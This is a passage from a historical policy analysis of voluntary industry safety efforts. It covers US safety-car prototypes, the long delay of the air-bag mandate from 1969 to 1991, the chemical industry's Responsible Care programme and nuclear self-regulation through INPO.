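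But the outside firms, AMF and Fairchild, also built heavy cars out of costly materials, even though they were competing for another contract and had good reason to please the Department. Jalopnik's *How The U.S. Government Killed The Safest Car Ever Built* puts the first three American prototypes, including GM's, at more than 5,000 pounds each. The other two were presumably AMF's and Fairchild's, since those firms built theirs before Ford and GM did. (The Chicago show's history, in *start from the beginning*, gives GM's car a lower figure of 4,700, presumably pounds.) GM used aluminium body panels, AMF made its doors from aluminium honeycomb and Fairchild used stainless steel. Some Europeans also built heavy, costly cars. Zwischengas' *Safe is safe* (2012) describes one safety car that weighed over two tons, was 30 cm longer than the ordinary saloon, had only four seats and would have been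 immensely expensive to produce.

The specification is probably enough to explain the weight. GM's engineers also seem to have taken the work seriously. They simulated the crushing of the car and the movement of its occupants, then checked the design in crash tests (Bakewicz, Fischer et al., 1973). This does not quite disprove Nader's charge, because a company could work hard on a car that it expected nobody to buy. But he offered no document or witness to show that this was GM's plan, so the charge is unproven.

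Dynamic Science's tests could not have settled the matter, because they measured a car's performance, not its cost in mass production. Rothberg thinks the programme aimed from the beginning for a "superior technological exemplar" rather than equipment that a carmaker could sell. If he is right, GM and Ford had no need to sabotage anything, because a car that honestly met the specification could still make the goal look absurd.

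### The argument over engineers

Ralph Millet, president of the Automobile Importers of America, complained at the Washington conference that the ESVs and new rules competed for the same engineers. He was speaking for foreign manufacturers. Volpe had said that the ESV project took "tens of thousands of scarce engineering man-hours", and Millet repeated the phrase. He said NHTSA's published plan for future standards needed the same people but differed from the ESVs on injury limits, visibility and several other matters, so manufacturers did not know which to design for. He asked for a moratorium on at least the planned rules that conflicted with ESV findings.

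Douglas Toms, the head of NHTSA, conceded much of this. He said that his own scientists and engineers disagreed about how to fit the plan to the ESV results, and that he had no clear answer. The conflict between the two specifications was therefore real, but the claimed shortage of engineers is less convincing. An engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, so even 90,000 hours would have occupied only 45 engineers for a year, across all the companies in the programme. Volpe may have understated the effort, but Millet gave no figure of his own.

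Brenken went further than Millet and asked whether NHTSA would hold back new requirements until the ESV tests ended in 1974 and someone had compared the costs and benefits. He also wanted lead times of five to seven years for the stricter rules. Toms said that NHTSA did testing and rulemaking all the time, that the two had to complement each other, and that it would not wait so long for most rules. On costs, his colleague Robert Carter said that NHTSA had trouble getting accurate figures from the industry, and Toms told the delegates that they were "really not very helpful on that subject". Carter also complained that companies often ignored early notices of a rule and raised problems only once the rule had a date.

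So companies used the programme to argue against binding rules, or at least for delaying them, while the government that ran it told them it would lead to rules. Toms did not grant the moratorium, but missing research was a respectable reason to wait, and some research would be missing as long as the prototypes were unfinished.

### Nissan's 2,200-pound car

On April 16, 1973, Nissan vice-president Soichi Kawazoe gave a House subcommittee a very different account of what was possible. According to Nader, who welcomed the testimony, Kawazoe said that Nissan had designed a 2,200-pound production model, equipped with an air bag, in which occupants would survive a 50 mph barrier crash. He added that occupants of the next version might survive one at 60 mph. Volkswagen claimed to have met the 50 mph goal with a 3,200-pound car.

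The conference record partly supports them. Nissan had shown a Datsun 510 in Washington that it had modified for the 50 mph crash, and Albert Slechter of NHTSA's ESV office said the presentations had shown that such protection was potentially feasible. But the official American tests covered the four American sedans, and Japan ran its own programme. According to *Japan's ESV project advances Japanese safety engineering*, three companies took part, worked to Japanese specifications and set their own development goals. They announced their results in London in 1974, the year after Kawazoe testified, so when he spoke Congress had only Nissan's own claim that the car worked.

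A barrier test also makes a small car look safer than it is, because cars hit each other as well as walls, a point that Montabone, a Fiat engineer, raised in Washington. If a 2,200-pound car and a 4,400-pound car meet head-on at 50 mph each and stay locked together, the heavy car's speed changes by about 33 mph and the light car's by about 67. Passengers in the light car therefore face a much worse crash than the test represents. Engineers used the term "aggressiveness" for the harm a car does to whatever it hits. Clavel, a delegate from Citroën, doubted that a very small car could meet the limit on aggressiveness and still leave its occupants enough space to survive at 50 mph. Slechter told him that NHTSA might lower the speed if the data supported it.

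By the next conference, in Kyoto in March 1973, the Department was openly considering this. James Beggs, the departing undersecretary, spoke there (*Conference opening*, Beggs, Nakamura and Wagner, 1973). According to Nader, Beggs recommended lowering protection levels and extending the 50 mph goal into the mid-1980s. Nader called this a "disgraceful surrender" to Detroit when two foreign companies had already met the target. The new secretary, Claude Brinegar, assured Nader that this was not the Department's policy. After Kyoto, the Swiss motoring paper *Automobil Revue* concluded that the safety car was still a research object, far removed from reality.

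In Washington, opponents of a 50 mph rule could therefore cite GM's prototype as evidence that the rule would make family cars enormous, and supporters could cite Nissan's. This evidence depended largely on what the Department had asked for. If it had set a limit of 2,500 pounds in 1970, GM and Ford could not have entered the cars they built, and the argument would have started from designs like Nissan's. If Dynamic Science had then tested a Nissan against an American sedan, the small car might have become evidence for the opponents.

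### What reached the standards

Peter Gerosa, a British transport official, said in Washington that Britain tried to establish that a standard was technically feasible before making it law. Otherwise a government might have to postpone or weaken the rule later and would lose credibility. He said ESV prototypes could prove feasibility, but added that motorists paid for every requirement and that governments still had to show it was worth the money.

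In the United States, this last step largely failed. In September 1974 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *Improvements Needed in Planning and Using Motor Vehicle Safety Research*. According to Rothberg, its main criticism was that NHTSA had been unable to apply the ESV results to new or better standards. The cars had performed better than the law required, but the research staff had spent their time testing them against the specification and refining the specification for the next prototypes, and nobody had worked out which achievements could become rules. NHTSA had no coordinated plan stating what research each standard needed, and standards came years after the research behind them was finished. The cars were also the wrong size by then.

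None of these failures required resistance from carmakers. There is also no good evidence that the ESVs delayed a rule that would otherwise have passed. Companies asked for delay, but NHTSA itself failed to turn the results into standards. The conferences have long outlasted the cars and continue as the Enhanced Safety of Vehicles series. NHTSA's *Proceedings of the 27th International Technical Conference* lists new members including Canada, Australia, South Korea and the European Commission.

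### The Minicars Research Safety Vehicle

NHTSA began again in January 1974 with the Research Safety Vehicle, or RSV. This time it wanted a small, economical car suited to mass production, and it hoped to use the results in standards for the 1980s. Ford and Volkswagen offered ideas, but the work, eventually worth $30 million, went to two independent engineering firms, Calspan and Minicars. Calspan modified small French-built Simcas that Chrysler had donated. Minicars, which had worked on AMF's ESV, designed a new car.

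Minicars set out to protect four people in a 50 mph front or side crash while using as little fuel as possible. It built 14 cars, with Honda Accord engines and plastic bumpers and wings that could withstand a 10 mph impact. The most advanced version had two-stage air bags, run-flat tyres, and anti-lock brakes linked to a radar that could sense a coming crash. Jalopnik reports about 32 miles per gallon in test drives. Crash tests suggested that people could walk away from most collisions at up to 50 mph with minor injuries, which weakened the old objection that a safe car had to be huge. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, makes the same point in *Research Safety Vehicle (RSV)*, and counts some 60 cars built and tested in the whole programme.

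The Minicar was still not a production car. Its gullwing doors were unreliable, and it had no front seat belts. Don Friedman, who managed the project, observed that only 13 percent of Americans wore belts in 1980, and the team wanted to show how well air bags protected people who didn't.

In 1979 NHTSA started taking the car to motor shows and county fairs to convince carmakers that safety could sell. Ben Kelley of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made a television advertisement in which the actor Lorne Greene called it the safest car ever created, then said, "You can't buy it." The advertisement asked viewers to telephone NHTSA in support, and about 10,000 did. The calls showed that some people cared, but they were weaker evidence of demand than the seat-belt orders for Ford's 1956 models, because callers weren't committing to buy a car and this one had no price.

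Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, planned a further generation in 1980. It was to weigh 2,000 pounds and pass crash tests at 40 mph, a sign that even the programme's supporters had lowered the speed. The Reagan administration stopped the work in January 1981 and withdrew the advertisement. The remaining cars sat in the Department's basement until about 1990, when safety groups and NHTSA were fighting over whether stricter fuel-economy rules would lead to smaller cars and more deaths. A small car that did well in crashes helped the safety groups' case. NHTSA then had the cars destroyed, although the Smithsonian Institution had wanted one. On July 1, 1991, the agency ran the show car into a barrier at 50 mph with no dummies inside and the air bags switched off.

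Jerry Curry, then head of NHTSA, said that the cars were obsolete and that anyone who could learn from them had already done so. Friedman thought the agency was deliberately destroying evidence that carmakers could do much better. The timing makes his suspicion somewhat more plausible but doesn't prove a motive. Two cars survived because Minicars still had them in its workshop when the programme ended, and NHTSA later paid to restore one.

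Most of the Minicar's equipment reached the public through carmakers abroad. Anti-lock brakes and air bags became standard on European cars first, and Japanese companies introduced crash-sensing brakes in 2003. The U.S. government's frontal crash ratings, which inform buyers but do not bind manufacturers, use a 35 mph test, in which a car has about half the kinetic energy it would have at 50 mph. Friedman himself doubts that the RSV had much influence in its time.

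## Air bags: promised fleets and a postponed mandate, 1969 to 1991

While the Department of Transportation was paying for safety prototypes, it was also trying to make carmakers protect occupants of ordinary cars who did not wear seat belts. The Department of Transportation (1976) estimated that 15 percent of occupants wore a lap and shoulder belt and another 5 percent wore only the lap belt. A *passive restraint* works without any action by the occupant, so it can protect people who do not wear belts.

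Carmakers could choose between air bags and automatic belts. When a sensor detects a sudden loss of speed, typically equal to hitting a wall at 12 mph, an air bag inflates in 35 to 70 thousandths of a second. An automatic belt is a shoulder belt that moves into place when the door closes, and it is paired with a padded panel that stops the knees. Air bags do little in rollovers and side impacts, so the Department expected cars with air bags to need lap belts as well.

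The government first proposed an air-bag rule in June 1969, for cars built from January 1972, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Background Manual On The Occupant Restraint Issue* (1978). In May 1970 it widened the proposal to any passive restraint that kept the forces on test dummies within set limits in a 30 mph barrier crash, and moved the date to January 1973. Albaum quotes the notice as calling any avoidable delay "unconscionable".

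### General Motors' timetable

A few days later, carmakers from several countries met at a GM test track to discuss passive restraints. GM's president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts and was the industry's most powerful supporter of air bags, but he told the delegates he could not say when air bags would be ready for mass production. Six weeks later, at a government hearing in Washington, GM presented a detailed timetable. It would install 150,000 air-bag systems in its 1973 models, have capacity for a million the next year, and make air bags standard on all its 1975 cars and light trucks. GM did not explain how it had moved from open-ended testing to exact production figures. It offered the timetable as an alternative to the government's schedule, and in August it asked the government to delay the rule until January 1975.

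Ford pressed for delay in private. On April 27, 1971, its two top executives, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, met President Nixon in the Oval Office, and Iacocca complained about the cost of air bags. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to have Transportation Secretary Volpe stop the regulations. Volpe objected strongly but lost. After negotiations with the industry, the government postponed mandatory passive restraints until August 1975. In the meantime, carmakers could install an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. A White House aide reported to Nixon that the companies found the new rule entirely acceptable but would say in public that they had wanted a later date.

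Demonstrations had little to do with this two-year delay. The courts caused the next delay. Every American carmaker except GM challenged the rule, and in December 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the government's power to require technology that was not yet fully developed. But the court sent the rule back to NHTSA because the specified test dummy gave results that varied too much. NHTSA replaced it with a dummy that GM had helped develop.

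GM's plans meanwhile shrank in steps.

| Date | GM's plan | State of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| June 1970 | Air bags on all 1975 models, with capacity for a million cars a year earlier | Proposed for January 1973 |
| June 1973 | Plans for 100,000 cars in 1974 and a million in 1975 put on hold | Mandate due in August 1975, but no approved test dummy |
| August 1973 | 50,000 cars in 1974 and 100,000 in 1975 | New dummy approved |
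| Early 1974 | 150,000 now "probably too high" | NHTSA proposes waiting until 1977 models |
| 1974 to 1976 | About 10,000 built, then production ends | Postponed again |

*Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a 1982 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, found that carmakers across the industry had repeatedly responded to proposed rules by proposing to introduce air bags or automatic belts on their own. Whenever the government altered or delayed a rule, the companies changed their plans, "invariably in the direction of limiting introduction". The study noted that this was still happening in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

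The finding is better evidence of when GM made its cuts than of why. A company that expects a mandate has good commercial reasons to tool up for it and to stop if the mandate goes away. GM also had troubles that had little to do with regulation. It sold air bags only on large cars, which became hard to sell after the oil embargo began in October 1973, and Cole retired in September 1974. GM told NHTSA in 1975 that it had spent $60 million on air bags and was losing $250 on each system it sold, which suggests that the project was more than a gesture. But whatever the reason for each cut, a regulator who had relaxed the rule because of the timetable would have ended up with only about 10,000 cars with air bags.

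### Waiting for the fleet

In October 1973 GM asked NHTSA to decide the rule's future using data from the cars GM was about to sell. Until there were enough data, GM wanted carmakers to still be free to choose belts. The Center for Auto Safety, which Nader had helped found, doubted that the cars GM planned to build would be in enough crashes to support a conclusion.

The Center was right. By May 1975 GM could report only 44 air-bag deployments, mostly at low speeds, and it argued that these were too few to justify replacing belts. That argument was statistically sound, but GM also decided how many air-bag cars to build and how hard to sell them. A company that opposed the mandate therefore controlled how much evidence there was to support it.

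Accounts differ on how hard GM tried to sell air bags. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 1976 that dealers had discouraged customers who asked for them. When the paper asked Cole whether the company had created a desire for air bags, he said no, and a later GM president, E.M. Estes, admitted on television that GM "didn't really push" them. But a consulting firm that studied the episode for NHTSA found no lack of commitment at GM. It blamed uninterested dealers and custom
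worries that GM's research had missed. The executives' admissions are hard to dismiss, but poor marketing and weak demand may both have contributed.

### The interlock revolt

The interlock appeared on 1974 models and raised belt use. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 44 percent of city drivers with interlocks wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8 percent in cars that had only a buzzer and a light. But drivers hated the interlock, and many owners had it disconnected. Newspapers reported faulty interlocks that left people stranded. By October 1973, NHTSA had received over 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that more than 98 percent were hostile.

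In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to abolish the requirement. Although the required device was not a passive restraint, it had made passive restraints politically dangerous too. The law President Ford signed in October abolished the requirement and gave Congress 60 days to veto any future rule that required something other than seat belts.

In February 1975 George Eads, an economist in the president's executive office, suggested a large demonstration in which the federal government would pay to equip 500,000 cars a year with air bags. He wanted to avoid locking the country into a costly rule if NHTSA's assumptions proved wrong. Ford and Chrysler supported a massive field test. James Gregory, the head of NHTSA, had no objection to a demonstration but refused to suspend rulemaking during it. Before he left office in 1976, he recommended requiring passive protection for drivers in 1980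 models and for front-seat passengers two years later.

### Coleman's decision

The decision was left to William Coleman, the transportation secretary. His June 1976 notice listed five options, including a mandate starting with the 1980 model year and a federal field test. The Department of Transportation warned in the notice that a field test might delay the benefits of passive restraints by up to five years.

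Coleman announced his decision on December 6, 1976, a month after Gerald Ford had lost the presidential election. He found that passive restraints were technically feasible and that air bags could be made for about $100 a car. Air bags in the front of every car would prevent about 12,100 deaths a year if a fifth of people also wore lap belts. Seat belts, at the rate at which people then wore them, prevented about 3,000. Laws that got 70 percent of people to wear lap and shoulder belts would prevent nearly as many deaths as air bags, 11,500, but no state had passed one and Coleman did not expect any to.

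He then declined to require passive restraints. "I made up my mind that air bags work," Time quoted him as saying. "But they cannot be imposed instantly on people." He feared that the public would reject an unfamiliar device, as it had rejected the interlock, and that Congress would then overturn the rule. His department estimated that this would cost the industry $600 million and damage public trust in safety regulation generally. He therefore asked carmakers to sell 500,000 cars with passive restraints over two years, beginning in September 1978. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (1979) later described the purpose as smoothing the public's reception of the new systems.

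Eads made his proposal to find out whether air bags were worth the money. Coleman thought he already knew, and he intended his demonstration to change opinion.

Coleman's reading of public opinion was questionable. An IIHS survey had found that about 80 percent of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action from them, and even the carmakers' association had polling in which licensed drivers objected less to an air-bag law than to a seat-belt law. But a GM survey of Oldsmobile buyers found that only 1 percent would be very interested in an air bag at $300, though about a third would be at $100. Coleman's fear of Congress was easier to defend, since Congress had voted by a huge margin two years earlier to kill the interlock. Albaum, who sat on the IIHS board and says he is not neutral, concludes that Coleman and Gregory both somewhat overestimated the public's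 resistance.

### The terms

Negotiations ran through Christmas. On January 18, 1977, two days before the administration left office, the Department announced contracts with four carmakers. Ford would build 140,000 cars with driver's air bags in the 1980 and 1981 model years, charge buyers $50 for the air bag and spend $2 million on promotion. GM would have the capacity to make 300,000 cars with air bags, most of them with protection for everyone in the front seat, and would spend between $5 million and $15 million on promotion. Mercedes-Benz would make 2,250 cars with air bags. Volkswagen, which already sold cars with automatic belts, would supply at least 125,000 of them between 1975 and 1980.

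The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave a much lower figure, saying that Ford and GM had together promised at least 60,000 air-bag cars. The two figures are probably compatible, because manufacturers could promise capacity for 300,000 cars without committing to build that many. If so, the guaranteed fleet was about an eighth of the size Coleman had requested.

The companies could also end the agreements if the Department proposed a new passive-restraint rule. Carmakers insisted on this clause, and Coleman gave in. It made the exchange unusually explicit, since the companies committed to the demonstration only as long as the government did not move towards a mandate.

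### Adams revives the rule

Brock Adams, the Democrat who succeeded Coleman, proposed a new rule in March 1977 and declared the demonstration "out the window". He doubted that the law allowed him to reject a safety standard because consumers might dislike it. He also thought the interlock was a poor comparison, since it had forced people to act and passive restraints did not. The contracts implied a further delay of five to eight years, just as fuel-economy rules were about to make cars smaller and more dangerous in a crash.

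At hearings in April, Adams repeatedly asked carmakers why they had almost stopped developing passive restraints once the government eased the pressure. American Motors replied that it was a "very complex and intricate subject". Most manufacturers wanted him to bring back the Coleman programme so they could test air bags properly. Cole, by then retired from GM, had written in January that "another test will prove nothing" and that only a mandate would get passive restraints started. At the hearing he still favoured passive restraints but said the industry would need six years to solve the problems of mass production and liability.

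On June 30, 1977, Adams ordered passive restraints for large cars from September 1981, medium-sized cars from 1982 and all cars from 1983. He relied on Coleman's findings that the technology was feasible, affordable and effective. GM had used its small fleet as a reason to wait, but those cars had supplied much of the road experience behind the findings and so helped to justify the mandate.

Nader, in *Politics Delayed Car Safety*, thought three years was ample time. He also criticised the schedule because Adams and his staff would be gone by the time the rule took effect, and the long wait would give the industry a "second strike capability". Congress declined to veto the rule, and the appeals court upheld it in 1979, two years before the first deadline.

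### The rescission and the Supreme Court

Nader's prediction proved correct. The Reagan administration took office in January 1981, when American carmakers were losing money and asking for relief from regulation. It postponed the rule by a year, and in October NHTSA rescinded it. By then the carmakers planned to meet the rule almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could easily unfasten and leave unfastened, and NHTSA said it could no longer be confident that the rule would save many lives.

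The insurance company State Farm sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. In June 1983 the Court held that the rescission was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring air bags, which it had itself found effective. Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the air bag and lost. Five justices also held that NHTSA had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly.

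The decision obliged the Department only to give better reasons or write a new rule, and in July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the new secretary, wrote one. Carmakers had to put passive restraints in 10 percent of their 1987 cars, 25 percent of their 1988 cars, 40 percent of their 1989 cars and all their 1990 cars. A car with an air bag earned extra credit towards the early quotas. Dole's department had again considered a demonstration programme as an alternative, but she instead included a provision that the rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied for seat-belt laws, and many states passed them, but not enough met the conditions.

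Air bags then spread faster than the rule required. In 1987 the Department made them easier to adopt by letting cars with a driver's air bag keep an ordinary belt on the passenger's side for several more years. In 1988 Chrysler, now run by Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon about air bags, began making driver's air bags standard. Buyers preferred air bags to automatic belts because they thought air bags were safer. In 1991 Congress required air bags in all new cars and light trucks, phased in by the late 1990s.

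Even this success does not show that the market alone would have made air bags common. Carmakers had to install some kind of passive restraint by 1990, so customers were mostly choosing between an air bag and an unpopular automatic belt. Without the rule, they could have bought a cheaper car with neither.

### What the delay cost

By Coleman's figures, air bags and belts together would save 12,100 lives a year once every car had air bags, 9,100 more than the 3,000 that belts were already saving. The Department of Transportation assumed a fleet of 100 million cars and 10 million new ones a year. Each year's cars therefore make up a tenth of the fleet and stay on the road for about ten years, so building one year's cars without air bags would lead to roughly 9,100 more deaths over the life of those cars.

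Other estimates from the time were similar. In 1974, NHTSA had calculated 8,900 lives per model year. Nader, in *Why the Delay in Saving Lives*, used IIHS evidence to estimate that thirty lives were lost for every day of delay, or about 11,000 a year.

All of these estimates were probably much too high. They relied on test results, engineering judgment and a few dozen real crashes. NHTSA rated the air bag alone as 40 percent effective in preventing deaths, but its later studies of cars on the road found that air bags reduced drivers' deaths by roughly 11 to 14 percent. GM's engineers had come closer in 1973, when they reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that air bags alone would have saved 18 percent of the victims. If air bags prevented 12 percent of the 27,200 occupant deaths a year that the Department assumed, they would save about 3,300 lives per model year.

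| Delay | Official figures | Later effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Coleman's decision to Adams's rule, 206 days | 5,100 lives | 1,900 lives |
| The five to eight years that the demonstration implied | 45,500 to 72,800 lives | 16,500 to 26,400 lives |
| GM's 1970 target to Dole's full rule, 15 model years | 136,500 lives | 49,500 lives |

The first row assumes that Coleman would have issued the same rule as Adams, with the same lead time, and that a later administration would have left it alone. The second estimates the loss the demonstration might have caused if Adams had let it run and a mandate had followed. The third is an upper limit, because belt use rose after 1984 and some cars had passive restraints before 1990. All three assume that carmakers would have chosen air bags. If they had chosen detachable belts, as they planned in 1981, the loss from delay would depend on how many people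 left the belts connected.

Only the delay in the first row followed directly from the decision to hold a demonstration. Nixon's intervention, the court ruling on test dummies, the backlash against seat belt interlocks and the 1981 rescission account for most of the rest.

### The case for more testing

The evidence on air bags was thin in 1976, though Coleman's critics treated further testing as a pretext. Even Gregory, who wanted the mandate, called the field data its "Achilles heel". Nearly all of the about 12,000 air-bag cars on the road were large, while the mandate would cover small cars, which stop more abruptly in a crash and leave less room for a bag. NHTSA had documented 89 deployments, with four deaths. One of the dead was a baby thrown into the dashboard by hard braking before the crash, and two were in cars so badly crushed that no restraint could have helped.

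By 1979 the record was better. According to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, GM's air-bag cars had covered more than 700 million miles with 5 deaths and 62 moderate to critical injuries, half the 10 and 124 that statisticians would have expected. The injury figures are fairly persuasive, but the death figures are less so, because chance alone would produce five or fewer deaths about one time in fifteen.

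The most serious objection to air bags was the danger to children. Ford's tests in 1969 had shown that an inflating bag could strike a standing child hard enough to kill. Researchers working for GM later found that bags could seriously injure or kill baboons placed out of position, and GM changed its design. In 1976 the Department concluded that the danger was not significant. IIHS had observed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping centres and found only 123 in positions where a bag would hit them early in its inflation.

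That confidence was misplaced. When passenger air bags became common in the 1990s, they killed children and small adults who were too close when the bag inflated, often in minor crashes that the victims would otherwise have survived. NHTSA had confirmed more than 290 such deaths by 2009, most of them children; its *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) describes how it tracked them. The federal standard was partly to blame, because it required bags to protect an unbelted adult dummy at 30 mph, and to do that they had to inflate forcefully. NHTSA later allowed weaker bags and then required more advanced ones. The deaths were few compared with the roughly 50,000 lives that NHTSA credits frontal air bags with saving between 1987 and 2017, but they were a real harm from a requirement that regulators had got partly wrong.

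Coleman's demonstration might not have revealed the problem. The cars on the road by early 1978 had produced 185 deployments in 558 million miles. At the same rate, 500,000 cars driven 10,000 miles a year would produce about 3,300 deployments in two years. Those would have been enough to show that NHTSA's estimate of 40 percent was too high, and to provide data on smaller cars if the companies included them. But deaths caused by the bag were so rare that a fleet of this size could easily have had none.

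### The four questions

Carmakers made both offers when a rule was near. GM presented its 1970 timetable at a hearing on the proposed mandate, and carmakers signed the 1977 contracts while a mandate was one of the government's formal options. But the government had asked for the second offer, and Coleman had decided against a mandate before the companies agreed to it. He used the demonstration instead of one. It is unknown whether he would have ordered air bags if no demonstration had been possible, but he would have feared Congress just as much.

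GM's 10,000 air-bag cars went beyond what the law required and gave the public its first substantial experience of air bags. Adams cancelled the January 1977 contracts more than two years before production was due to start, so they produced no air-bag cars.

Companies used both offers against the rule. GM asked regulators to wait for its fleet, and the carmakers put a clause in Coleman's contracts letting them withdraw if the government proposed a mandate. In 1977 they asked Adams to restore the demonstration in place of his rule. This episode ties a voluntary demonstration to the absence of a rule more directly than any earlier one.

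GM's offer also shrank as the mandate became less likely, from air bags in every car to about 10,000 cars. The Office of Technology Assessment found this pattern often enough, and at enough companies, that the oil crisis and Cole's retirement cannot fully explain it. On this evidence, the air-bag fleets did substitute for regulation, but only briefly. The contracts held off a new proposal for only two months, while carmakers got far longer delays from a private meeting with Nixon and from the election of Reagan.

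## Chemical and nuclear self-regulation, and the tests of whether pledges stop rules, 1979 to 2019

After two serious accidents, the American nuclear and chemical industries promised to supervise themselves. This was harder to check than the carmakers' air-bag offers, because a regulator could count cars. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that began in Canada and had spread to 45 countries by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

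### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted the programme in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, add that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that the codes emerged in industries that the public and the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

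Members had to adopt six codes with over 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to customers' handling of chemicals. The codes prescribed activities but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but let each company decide their size and where to make them. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

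Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association did not require outside verification. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

Scholars disagreed about whether such a code could work. Optimists expected shame in front of other executives, new professional norms and shared technical advice to get the worst companies to comply. Sceptics thought those companies would join to protect themselves. If outsiders cannot tell members apart, a heavy polluter benefits from the group's reputation without paying to clean up, and after an accident it can tell a court that it followed accepted practice.

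The programme came too late to prevent the first major law after Bhopal, a 1986 act of Congress that required factories to report their toxic releases to the public. In 1990, a year after the association adopted the codes, Congress ordered federal rules on preventing chemical accidents. The 1986 law made it possible to find out whether Responsible Care worked, because the reports covered both members and non-members.

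### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996. Members were large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

Pounds of chemicals released are a poor measure of harm, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They took the weights from the government's thresholds for reporting a spill, which were one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, such as isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then calculated the normal releases for a plant of a given size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level.

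Members of the programme were dirtier than non-members of the same size and line of business, and in the main comparison they also improved more slowly. A stricter test compared each firm only with itself over time and found no significant difference, but it was weak because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

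Across the whole industry, toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade, and the improvement sped up after 1990. That acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care, while members were improving no faster than before. An industry spokesman could still have cited the industry-wide figures as evidence for the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

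The members may instead have shown poor results because they reported their releases more honestly or had already made the cheapest cuts. The statistical models also explained only a small part of the differences between firms, because pollution tends to change in jumps, such as when a plant installs new equipment or has an accident.

Another problem is that companies chose whether to join. If companies expecting trouble were more likely to sign up, members would compare badly with non-members even if the code did some good. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted whether a firm would join from the characteristics of its other plants, assuming that these did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They found that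 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of that decline. The assumption may not hold, because a firm's plants often share managers and budgets.

The same researchers got the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. The code worked for accidents plausibly because companies already had strong reasons to prevent them. Unlike an extra ton of solvent vapour, an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news the same day.

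Research on other voluntary pollution programmes is similarly divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found them effective, useless or harmful. They add that officials still like such programmes partly because they do not require an act of Congress.

### Auditors and a security code

The industry changed the programme after this criticism. In 2002 its representative, Yosie, replied to the findings by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care, according to a federal report mentioned in the Tuck School of Business' profile of King, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

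In 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor, so the pollution studies describe a weaker version of the programme than the current one. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at members' plants with accidents at similar plants outside the programme, before and after 2005, across 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. This design measures the effect of adding auditors to an existing programme, so its results cannot change the findings for the years when companies assessed themselves.

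Yosie also mentioned a compulsory security programme, with outside verification, that the association had introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This programme is the most plausible example of Responsible Care holding off a law. In July 2002 a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill by Senator Jon Corzine to require security measures at chemical plants. The industry lobbied against the bill and pointed to its own code, and the full Senate never voted on it. Congress did not give the government general power to set security rules for chemical plants until October 2006. By then the association wanted a federal law, partly because many companies outside it had not paid for the same precautions. The code was probably not the only reason for the delay, since companies also objected strongly to a part of Corzine's bill that would have pushed them towards safer chemicals and processes.

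### How INPO supervises nuclear plants

The main difference between INPO and the early Responsible Care is that INPO inspects its members. Every U.S. commercial nuclear operator has belonged to it since it began. Its teams visit each plant periodically and judge it against performance objectives that often go beyond the law. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues. In 2006 it also borrowed more than 600 people from the industry for short assignments, many of them on inspection teams, so the engineers inspecting a plant often ran similar equipment at their own plants.

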